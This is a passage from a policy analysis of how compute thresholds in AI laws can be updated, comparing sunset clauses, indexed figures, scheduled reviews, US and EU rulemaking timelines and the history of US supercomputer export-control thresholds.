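A sunset clause is worthwhile if the extra chance of an update, times what the update adds, exceeds the chance of a lapse times what the old law was still worth. Suppose a sunset raises the chance of an update from 30 to 60 percent. If the old law keeps 60 percent of its value, the sunset is worthwhile only if the chance of a lapse is below 20 percent. If the old law keeps just 20 percent, the sunset is worthwhile however likely a lapse is.

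The case for a sunset is stronger when a law imposes heavier duties. For a law that mainly requires reports and safety plans, w is probably fairly high. A threshold that has drifted too high still covers the biggest training runs, where new dangers are most likely to appear first, and reporting is a small burden. The risk of a lapse isn't small either, because Congress has yet to pass a first law on frontier AI and can't be counted on to renew one on time. An outdated ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, by contrast, may do more harm than good. If it does, w is below zero and a lapse is an improvement.

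A legislature can avoid much of this dilemma by letting the figure expire while the duties continue. It could also tie the expiry to evidence. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, distinguishes sunsets that depend on a condition from those with a fixed date, and classifies them by how much legal certainty they offer. For instance, a compute figure could expire once more than one in ten models that pass a test of cyberattack ability had used less compute than the threshold. Developers would find a condition like this harder to plan around than a date, and someone would have to test models below the threshold.

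Either way, the law needs a fallback figure. A figure that is too low is more likely to be corrected than one that is too high, because developers have more reason to contest their own inclusion than to report models that the law fails to cover.

### Figures that adjust themselves

Kysar's *Dynamic Legislation* (2019) defines dynamic laws as those that adjust to new circumstances by criteria the legislature chose in advance. American income-tax law, for example, adjusts several of its figures for inflation. Kysar prefers this method to sunsets, which disrupt planning and bring repeated crises as deadlines approach. Dynamic laws can be hard to design, because legislators need the right information at the start, so Kysar recommends them most where a good numerical index is available.

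American merger law has such an index. Companies must notify the federal government before a merger above a certain size, and since 2000 the law has required the government to adjust the thresholds yearly for changes in gross national product, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds and Fees Announced* (2026). Steptoe & Johnson's *FTC's 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (2026) gives the minimum transaction size as $50 million originally, $126.4 million in 2025 and $133.9 million in 2026. The Federal Trade Commission published the latest figure on January 16, and it took effect on February 17. The thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026).

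The revised merger threshold takes effect about a month after publication, because officials don't have to decide anything. Government statisticians measure the national product for other reasons, and no merging company can noticeably change it. But the index corrects only for economic growth, so the threshold would keep rising even if smaller mergers became more harmful to competition. AI also changes much faster. The merger threshold is now 2.7 times its original figure, and if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it changes by more than that in a single year.

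Whether a compute threshold can be indexed depends on its purpose. A rule meant to exempt cheap training runs could use the price of computing as its index, and a rule about the frontier could use the size of the largest run. A rule about a dangerous ability would have to track how fast the compute needed for that ability falls. Recent estimates of that rate range from 1.57-fold to at least 16-fold a year, so no legislature could safely write one into a formula.

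### A threshold set by the largest training run

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes how a frontier index might work. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would identify the model trained with the most compute so far. Any new model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute would face extra duties. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 operations, and it would rise as runs grew.

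Tying the threshold to the largest training run keeps the law from covering more and more ordinary models, but it worsens the opposite problem, in which dangerous models fall below the threshold. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the compute needed for some ability falls sixfold, the ratio between the threshold and that compute grows 30-fold a year, or 900-fold in two years. The paper notes that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

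If the threshold were set at one tenth of the largest training run, the regulator would need a reliable figure for that run, and developers often keep such figures secret. Publishing the exact threshold would reveal the figure to competitors, although rounding it would help. One wasteful company could also distort the rule for everyone. A single run of 5 × 10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26, and new models trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt from the duties despite being no safer than similar models from a few months earlier. Using the third-largest run of the past year would make the threshold harder to distort. Developers would also need to know the threshold before they start training, so the figure on the first day should probably apply to the whole run.

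### A threshold set by the best open model

The AI Diffusion rule, which the US Department of Commerce issued in January 2025, suggests another index. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes new controls on the weights, or parameters, of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the compute threshold was 10^26 operations, and the Bureau could raise or lower it. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, also describes the threshold as adjustable and lists the rule as defunct.

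Export controls on a closed model achieve little if a foreign buyer can download an equally capable open one. A law could automatically raise its threshold to the training compute of the best open model whenever that compute exceeded 10^26 operations. This would remove controls that had become pointless, but it would require public data on which open model is best and how much compute was used to train it.

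The formula would fail if an open developer found a more efficient method. If the best open model took only 5 × 10^25 operations but matched closed models trained with 3 × 10^26, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and the controls on those closed models would continue for no good reason. A capability test would serve this aim better than a compute threshold. If the law considered only size, a company could also free its closed models from control by releasing a large but mediocre open model.

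The idea also suits export controls better than safety duties. If an open model can help someone build a weapon, the spread of that ability is a reason for more testing and better defenses. A safety threshold that rose with open models would excuse developers from testing comparable closed models just as the ability spread.

### Compute combined with money

California's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of this narrow scope but expects the compute figure to need repeated updates. It also describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute figure and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

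Dollar figures drift too, but at different rates. The table assumes that each year the largest training run uses five times as much compute, a dollar buys 49 percent more compute, and a given ability takes one-sixth as much compute to reach.

| Trigger | Drift from the frontier in one year | Drift from a given ability in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | 5-fold too low | 6-fold too high |
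| Fixed cost of training | 3.4-fold too low | 9-fold too high |
| One tenth of the largest run | None | 30-fold too high |

A fixed cost threshold keeps up with the frontier somewhat better than a fixed compute threshold, because the same money buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, Michigan's $5 million would have bought about 7 × 10^24. Two years later, it would buy about 1.6 × 10^25. But a fixed cost threshold is worse at catching models with a given ability, because better methods and cheaper chips both lower the cost of training them.

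One advantage of total spending over the compute count is that a company's accounts should include what it spent on teacher models, synthetic data and failed experiments, much of which the legal compute totals omit. But regulators would need audited accounts and a definition of AI spending, and companies could try to move costs to a partner or subsidiary. Revenue is easier to audit but less closely tied to a model's capability, since a well-funded laboratory with no product yet may have a very capable model and almost no revenue.

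California's law requires a company to meet both the compute and revenue tests, so the revenue test only narrows the law. If either high compute or high spending were enough, the law could cover a company that trained a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, but it would also cover some large companies whose models are harmless.

### Reviews on a fixed schedule

None of these formulas lowers the threshold as dangerous abilities come to take less compute, so officials still have to judge when to lower it. A scheduled review at least obliges them to consider the question. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and environmental groups have gone to court to enforce it. The agency didn't tighten its 1978 standard for lead in air until 2008, when it cut the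 limit to a tenth of its earlier level. A fixed date gives outsiders something to sue over, which the EU AI Act's "when necessary" does not, but it can't guarantee a timely change.

Australia adds an expiry date to the review. According to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*, many Australian regulations end automatically after ten years, and the Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of them up to 18 months in advance. This warning reduces the risk that a regulation lapses by accident. Ten years would be far too long for a compute threshold, since even at the lowest recent estimate, a 1.57-fold fall each year, the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of about 90 in that time.

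Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2021 report by Bennear and Wiener for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. All the agencies surveyed said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, and improvement was more likely where the underlying science or technology was changing. The agencies were judging their own work, so they may have overstated the benefit. The report also found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews if they had a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". This finding is more useful for AI laws, and it supports California's yearly deadline over the European wording.

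In their comments for the Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete by default and warn that legislatures will probably leave out a way to update it unless someone insists. They cite SB 1047, saying its final version allowed only an adjustment for inflation. That appears to be a mistake, since the vetoed bill also required yearly updates to both compute thresholds, but SB 53 did leave out a way to update its threshold, as they predicted.

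Arnold and Bernardo identify three obstacles to updating: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews at predictable times, set procedures, enough staff and data, and the ability to act between reviews in urgent cases. A purpose clause would address the fear of overreach by limiting how far an update may go. One of their examples would limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. These two criteria call for different thresholds, so an agency could raise or lower a single threshold and still comply.

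Limits on the size of an update need similar care. Suppose a legislature lets an agency change the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, so that developers can plan. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls sixfold a year, the ratio of the threshold to that compute doubles every year, even if the agency always makes the largest cut allowed.

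## How quickly agencies can change technical figures

Once a review finds that a compute threshold is out of date, officials still have to replace it. Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which writers on technology law call the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert helped to establish the term in 2011 with an edited book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. One complaint in the book is that many laws assume technology will stay as it is. Another is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. A revisable threshold addresses the first complaint, but it will work only if officials are not too slow to revise it. Researchers have tested part of the second complaint on American agencies.

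David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but knows too little about its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Compute thresholds pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The Biden administration chose 10^26 before any model on the market had exceeded it. There is now evidence about such models, but three states have written the number into law. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that a government can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong.

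### Changing a number in the United States

A federal agency can change a threshold only if a statute gives it the authority. It must then normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and publishes a final rule. According to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year, the minimum is generally 60 days.

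A White House office also reviews significant rules and their estimated costs and benefits. A new compute threshold might need this review even if it cost developers less than $100 million a year, because the governing order also covers rules that raise "novel legal or policy issues". Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, finds from official data that a review typically takes about two and a half months. A rule may need one review before the agency proposes it and another before the agency issues the final version. Reviewers often ask for changes. Of 12 reviewed rules that GAO studied in a 2009 report, ten changed during the review, including five whose regulatory text changed.

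Anyone the new figure harms can then challenge it in court. A lawsuit does not normally stop a rule from taking effect, but a court can suspend the rule or strike it down, and agencies prepare for this from the start. Pierce (2012) explains in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that courts reject a final rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow it. An agency therefore has to get the rule close to its final form before it asks the public for comments. If it proposes a threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations and the comments convince it that 10^25 would be better, it may have to publish a second proposal and start the comment period again.

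### How long American rules take

GAO's 2009 report traced 16 rules, four from each agency it studied, from the start of work to publication. They took just over four years on average, with a median of about 3.4 years. The quickest, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The slowest, a Food and Drug Administration rule on drug labels for physicians, took nearly 14 years. Average times differed greatly between agencies.

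| Agency | Years before the proposal | Years from proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |

Sixteen rules are too few to represent federal rulemaking as a whole. The case most like a compute threshold is probably the Department of Transportation's fuel-economy standard for light trucks, which also revises a technical figure. That rule took 2.3 years, including eight months after the proposal. An agency revising a compute threshold for the first time would not have the kind of data and experience the department had built up from working on fuel-economy standards since the 1970s.

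Many administrative lawyers believe that American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer issue needed rules in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tested this claim on 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. It compared rules proposed before 1976 with those proposed later, when ossification had supposedly set in.

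Rulemaking slowed between the two periods. The department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them in the earlier period, but only about 40 percent in the later one. The share finished within a year fell from about 90 to 65 percent. But the department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year, and it abandoned hardly any more of its proposals than before. Only 17 rules took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee took their standard for "too slow" from the ossification literature, where one to two years is considered normal and five years a failure. By that standard, they found little evidence of a widespread problem.

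They also point out that some of the extra time went into explaining rules more fully. The average proposal from the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. The agency often dismissed public comments in a single sentence in its early rules, but later explained why it had accepted or rejected them.

Studies of the whole federal government have found similar times. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) analyzed 14,495 rules that agencies began between 1988 and 2006. In a later book chapter, summarized in The Regulatory Review, Yackee and Yackee found a median of 12 months from proposal to final rule and a mean of 18. Medians for individual agencies ranged from three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to 24 at the Food and Drug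 Administration. Rules that went through White House review also took a median of about a year.

The 2010 study found that rules reviewed by the White House tended to be finished faster, after accounting for budgets, deadlines and other differences. Review seemed to delay only rules that had already taken much longer than usual. The researchers suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will read, according to the law professor Cary Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). If so, sending more rules to the White House would not speed them up.

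Estimates of how long agencies take to issue rules with large economic effects differ. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, reports a median of 401 days for 361 such rules issued between 2005 and 2014, measured from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, reports an average of 2.4 years, and 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015. The figures conflict less than they seem to because Cato's is a median and Public Citizen's is a mean, which a few very slow rules can raise considerably. In Cato's data, 11 percent of the rules took more than five years.

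Pierce objects that Yackee and Yackee start timing rules too late, because agencies do much of their work before they publish a proposal. Pierce cites a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules, which found that the agency spent about four years on a rule before the proposal and one and a half years afterwards. Applying the same ratio to the Interior Department's rules, Pierce estimates that most took six to eight years in total.

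The objection is sound, but the estimate is probably too high. GAO's four EPA rules have the same averages as the 90 rules in that study, four years and one and a half years. At the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Transportation, however, the two stages took about equally long, so very long preparation may be more typical of EPA than of rulemaking in general. If the stages are about equal at other agencies, a rule that takes one year from proposal to publication takes about two years in all.

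Pierce's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that an average over all rules hardly reflects the high-stakes rules that the ossification thesis concerns. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, but only a hundred or so have high stakes. Most of the rest are uncontroversial, and nobody claims that those are slow. Some of Yackee and Yackee's own results support the objection. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but it finished fewer than 60 percent of its endangered species rules that quickly, even though many of them had legal deadlines. Rules on endangered species are often politically charged and depend on complicated science.

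A new compute threshold would be easy to write, since it might change only one number. But it would determine which companies face the heaviest duties, and the evidence for it would be as disputed as estimates of algorithmic progress. The first revision would probably be one of Pierce's slow rules. Later ones might become routine if the agency used the same method each time.

Politics also affects the timing. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, a 2017 article in the Journal of Politics, argues that agencies try to escape oversight by finishing rules quickly when the political climate is favorable and delaying them when it isn't. GAO adds that when the presidency changes parties, the new administration regularly asks agencies to delay rules published in the last days of the old one. An agency with evidence for a lower threshold could therefore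 wait until after an election to act on it.

Less evidence is available about the states, which have enacted all the American AI thresholds. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. Their answers suggest that state agencies issue numerous rules despite constraints like those on federal agencies. This is encouraging for a state that wants to let an agency set its threshold, but it doesn't currently help California, New York or Illinois, whose agencies can only recommend a new figure.

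### How far an American agency can redefine a covered model

Even if an agency can act quickly, a court may rule that it lacks the power to make the change. For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that an agency can still define a term if Congress explicitly tells it to. An agency that must argue Congress implied this power has a weaker case than before.

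The institute illustrates the difference with small electric motors. A federal law let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for them but did not explicitly let it define them. In 2010 the department decided that motors of up to 3 horsepower were small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because the court deferred to its reading. Today the court would compare the two readings and choose the better one, and the department might well lose.

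An AI law could have the same weakness. One draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to meet this description falls every year, so somebody has to work out the current figure. If a federal statute used the same words without saying who should do this, a developer could challenge any figure an agency published. An explicit power can also be too narrow. Congress might let an agency change the number of operations but not replace operations with another measure, and a new kind of model could then make operations a poor measure.

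A broad power carries a different risk, which is that a court may read it narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance. The institute imagines a licensing law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for covered models. After the department has used a compute threshold for ten years, a new kind of system matches the most capable models with little compute, so the department adds a test of capability. A skeptical court could rule that Congress had never clearly approved such a large extension of the licensing system. The department could then still make small corrections, but it could not add the capability test, which was the change it most needed.

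The institute also warned that the Supreme Court might tighten the nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from handing its legislative power to agencies. Under the existing test, Congress can delegate a decision if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and nearly every statute passes. The Court kept this test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect contributions from telephone companies to pay for universal service but had not set a rate. The Court voted six to three to reject the challengers' argument that the statute needed a numerical limit, because its description of what the money was for already limited how much the Commission could raise.

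The decision supports revisable thresholds because Congress doesn't have to write 10^26, or any other number, into a law, as long as the law describes which models it is meant to cover. But the decision doesn't change *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine. A statute that names the responsible agency and expressly lets it change both the figure and the unit of measurement would avoid most of these problems. So far, no federal statute on frontier models does this.

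### The European procedure

European law also limits what a legislature can delegate. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of a subject for legislation, so the Commission can amend only the non-essential parts of a law. The law must also state the purpose, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice explained that an element is essential if it requires a political choice that belongs to the legislature. The Commission appears to be allowed to replace 10^25 with another number, since the AI Act provides for it. Only Parliament and the Council could turn the presumption into a ban on training, because that would be a political choice.

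Under Article 97 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, the Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, adopts the new figure and notifies Parliament and the Council. Either can block the figure within three months, and can extend this period by another three. They cannot amend it, so if one objects, the Commission has to start again. If both say early on that they won't object, the figure can take effect sooner. The Commission's power to change the figure lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

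The last stage therefore takes three to six months unless both institutions waive it. Article 97 sets no time limit for the earlier stages, in which the Commission has to notice that the figure is outdated, gather evidence and consult. If we assume these take six months to a year, the whole change takes 9 to 18 months. No court has to approve the change first, though a developer could later ask the EU courts to annul it.

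The EU has amended the Act itself in less time than that. The Commission proposed a package of changes in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* enacted it on July 8, 2026, less than eight months later. Late technical standards had made the Act harder to comply with than expected, which created unusual pressure to amend it. Still, a delegated power is not always quicker than legislation. Its main advantage is that the Commission needs only the absence of an objection to set a new figure, rather than a majority vote in Parliament.

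### Faster routes and what they cost

American agencies can skip the proposal and comment period for "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They usually do this with an interim final rule, which can take effect on publication, and invite comments afterwards. GAO's 2026 report examined 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies claimed good cause for about 71 percent of them and asked for later comments on 99 percent. But outside the pandemic years, agencies issued only two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal.

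Gradual reductions in the compute needed for a given ability would probably not justify skipping the usual procedure. An agency that has known for years that better methods cause these reductions would struggle to call the latest one an emergency. A sudden drop would be a stronger justification, for example if a small developer released a model that could plan cyberattacks and had been built with a tenth of the compute that anyone thought necessary. Congress could also write a faster procedure into the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a statute can shorten or remove the comment period, exempt a rule from White House review, or set a deadline for the final version.

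The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has used interim final rules for AI more than once. In October 2023 it issued one that prohibited the sale of certain advanced AI chips to China. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it even waived the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect. The bureau has an advantage that a safety agency would lack, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs from notice and comment, and export controls are much closer to these than a threshold for domestic safety duties is.

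An agency that skips the comment period may make mistakes that the public would have caught. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog compares hundreds of proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions. Agencies kept only about a third of the proposed obligations unchanged and dropped most of them entirely. Comments may not explain every change, since an agency can also change its mind or come under new leadership. Still, the figure suggests that agencies would change or drop many first-draft obligations if they reviewed them again, and an interim final rule makes the first draft binding.

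An agency that makes a rule quickly can also withdraw it quickly. The AI Diffusion rule, an interim final rule with an adjustable compute threshold, took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, which was also the deadline for comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security told its officials not to enforce the rule and began to rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

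The announcement that the bureau would not enforce the Diffusion rule did not restore the earlier law. The rule had moved a 2023 license requirement for advanced chips into a different section of the regulations, so companies asked whether the requirement still applied. In June 2026, more than a year after the bureau stopped enforcing the rule, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the bureau had said the requirement still applied to buyers with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other places.

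Another of the bureau's interim final rules extended export restrictions to companies affiliated with those on the government's lists. It was in effect for even less time, from September 29 to November 9, 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended it for a year while China eased its own controls. A developer planning a training run of several months, and a model that it will sell for a year or more, could not rely on a threshold that changed this quickly. The ordinary procedure is slower, but it also makes a figure harder to abandon, because an agency normally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to adopt it.

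### Realistic lags

An ordinary American revision could take about 15 months if everything went well: three months to prepare a proposal, two and a half for White House review, two for public comments, three for the agency's response, another two and a half for review of the final rule, and two before it takes effect. The medians suggest a longer process. If a typical rule takes a year to prepare and another year from proposal to publication, the total is just over two years, including the delay before it takes effect.

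Where only the legislature can change the figure, the minimum time a change takes depends on the legislative calendar. If California's legislators acted on the Department of Technology's January report in the same year, the new figure would normally take effect the following January.

| Route | Assumptions | Time from finding to new figure |
|---|---|---|
| US interim final rule | Good cause or an exemption; evidence already gathered | 1 to 6 months |
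| EU delegated act | 6 to 12 months of preparation; no objection | 9 to 18 months |
| California statute | Legislature acts on the report in the same year | About 12 months |
| US rule, ordinary procedure | Clear authority; little opposition | 15 to 26 months |
| US rule, contested | Times like the average in GAO's cases or at EPA | 4 to 6 years, plus any lawsuit |

The first three rows are estimates of what the procedures permit, since no government has yet revised a compute threshold in an AI law by any of these routes. A lag of one to two years seems realistic for a regulator with clear powers and no determined opponents. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a new figure that takes 18 months to adopt would be about five times too high when it took effect.

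Most of the legal steps have fixed or minimum lengths, so an agency can save the most time before it publishes a proposal. It could measure algorithmic progress continuously, decide in advance how to turn the measurements into a threshold, and keep a draft ready. Arnold and Bernardo advise giving the responsible agency data, experts and a set procedure before it needs them, and the time saved is a practical reason to do so. An agency that starts collecting evidence only when a review is due could easily add a year to every figure in the table.

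## An earlier computing threshold: US export controls on computers

No government has yet revised a compute threshold in an AI law, but the United States spent more than a decade revising an older threshold for exports of fast computers. It raised the threshold almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, and in 2006 it replaced the measure the threshold was based on.

### Scoring a computer's speed

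In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to coordinate limits on exports to the Eastern Bloc. American officials worried about fast computers because such machines help with designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and hunting submarines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by officials in the Commerce and Defense departments, describes how the controls developed.

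From 1984 the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of the ten or so fastest computers, and of any new computer that exceeded an unpublished threshold of 100 million floating-point operations per second. Manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, with a threshold of 160 million operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1.

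In 1990, CoCom adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance, which estimates how many operations a computer's hardware could carry out in a second, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Unlike the older count, it includes arithmetic on whole numbers and adjusts for the length of the numbers a machine handles. Officials could calculate it from the hardware's specifications without running any software. Goodman and colleagues describe it as a rough indicator that let officials quickly pick out sales that deserved a closer look. Defenders of training compute as a regulatory measure want it to serve much the same purpose.

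### The sequence of thresholds

The figures before 1996 define a supercomputer, whose export required special safeguards. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by its level of concern about them. The later figures are the levels above which a sale to a tier 3 country needed a license. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
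|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military ones |
| February 2000, after an earlier increase in 1999 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the threshold nearly doubled every year, but the increases came unevenly. The first figure was soon too low. By 1993 the rules treated companies that made workstations, which are powerful desktop computers, as supercomputer makers. An employee of one such company, Silicon Graphics, raised the matter with President Clinton during a visit. That September a government committee proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. The United States had to negotiate the change with Japan, and the two countries settled on 1,500.

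The January 1996 threshold stood for about three and a half years. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the government raised it five times, increasing the level for civilian buyers 27-fold in all. According to a 1999 government statement published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the old level had become untenable because analysts expected tens of thousands of machines that had counted as high-performance computers in 1995 to be available within months, and American companies were about to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS. The statement adds that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between levels of computing power, so there was no natural place to put a threshold, just as there is none on the smooth curves of AI scaling laws.

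Some advisers had wanted to avoid fixed figures from the start. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called static thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them instead, though it did not represent the views of the main panel.

### The test of a workable range

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to tell whether any threshold could work at a given time. Their test requires that

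L ≤ T < U

T is the threshold. L is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't keep away from the countries they worry about, either because it sells in large numbers through many dealers or because those countries can build it themselves. U is the lowest speed needed for the military uses that the controls are still meant to prevent. T should be no lower than L, because governments can't control computers slower than that, and no higher than U, because the controls would then miss some computers fast enough for those military uses. If L rises above the speed needed for every use of concern, no threshold will work.

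To find U, they asked people who did such work for the smallest computer they could manage with. The answer often depends on time, since a code-breaker who needs a key within 24 hours gains little from a machine that takes a month. To find L, they looked at the sales, prices and sizes of commercial machines, and assumed that a model can no longer be controlled two years after its launch.

In mid-1995, L was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including acoustic sensor development and some radar processing, required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, required at least about 10,000. There was therefore a workable but narrow range. Most military uses, including essentially all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and code-breaking, already needed less than L. The controls could still be useful, but not for the reasons governments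 usually gave.

Both limits also change over time. The lower limit, L, rises as ordinary computers get faster, while the speed needed for a given task falls as programmers find better methods. New, more demanding uses can raise the upper limit again, but there is no guarantee that they will appear. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended a review at least once a year, and complained that the government tended to delay reviews until industry applied heavy pressure.

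Their figures also imply how long a threshold should last. If L grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the threshold after

log(T / L) / log g years

The study estimated L at about 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995 and predicted that it would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which implies a g of about 1.35. At that rate, a threshold of 7,000 would last about 1.7 years, until early 1997. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 and kept it until 1999, more than two years too long by this forecast. The forecast seems to have been reasonable for cheaper machines. In a later press release, the Bureau of Export Administration confirmed the study's prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

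The evidence used to apply the test was weaker than the test itself. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the government for basing the 1996 increase on the Stanford study, which in GAO's view lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and failed to assess what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman and colleagues, who had only about three months for the whole project, had left that second question to the intelligence agencies.

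In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found that the range was closing and judged controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but had trouble finding any that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that controls could still seriously hold back.

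### The wait that Congress imposed

In November 1997 Congress made the controls stricter and the threshold harder to raise through section 1211 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 (Counsel Stack reproduces the amended text). Anyone selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first. If Commerce or any of four other agencies objected within ten days, the seller needed a license.

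The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but had to send Congress a report on whether other countries sold computers between the old level and the new one, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level could take effect only after a waiting period.

The wait to raise the notification threshold was originally about six months. In August 2000 the president announced that the license threshold would rise to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, and the Bureau of Export Administration published the rule in October (*Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000). But the notification threshold was still 12,500 MTOPS and, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), could not rise to 28,000 until February 2001. In the meantime, someone selling a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a tier 3 country generally needed no license but still had to give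 notice and wait ten days.

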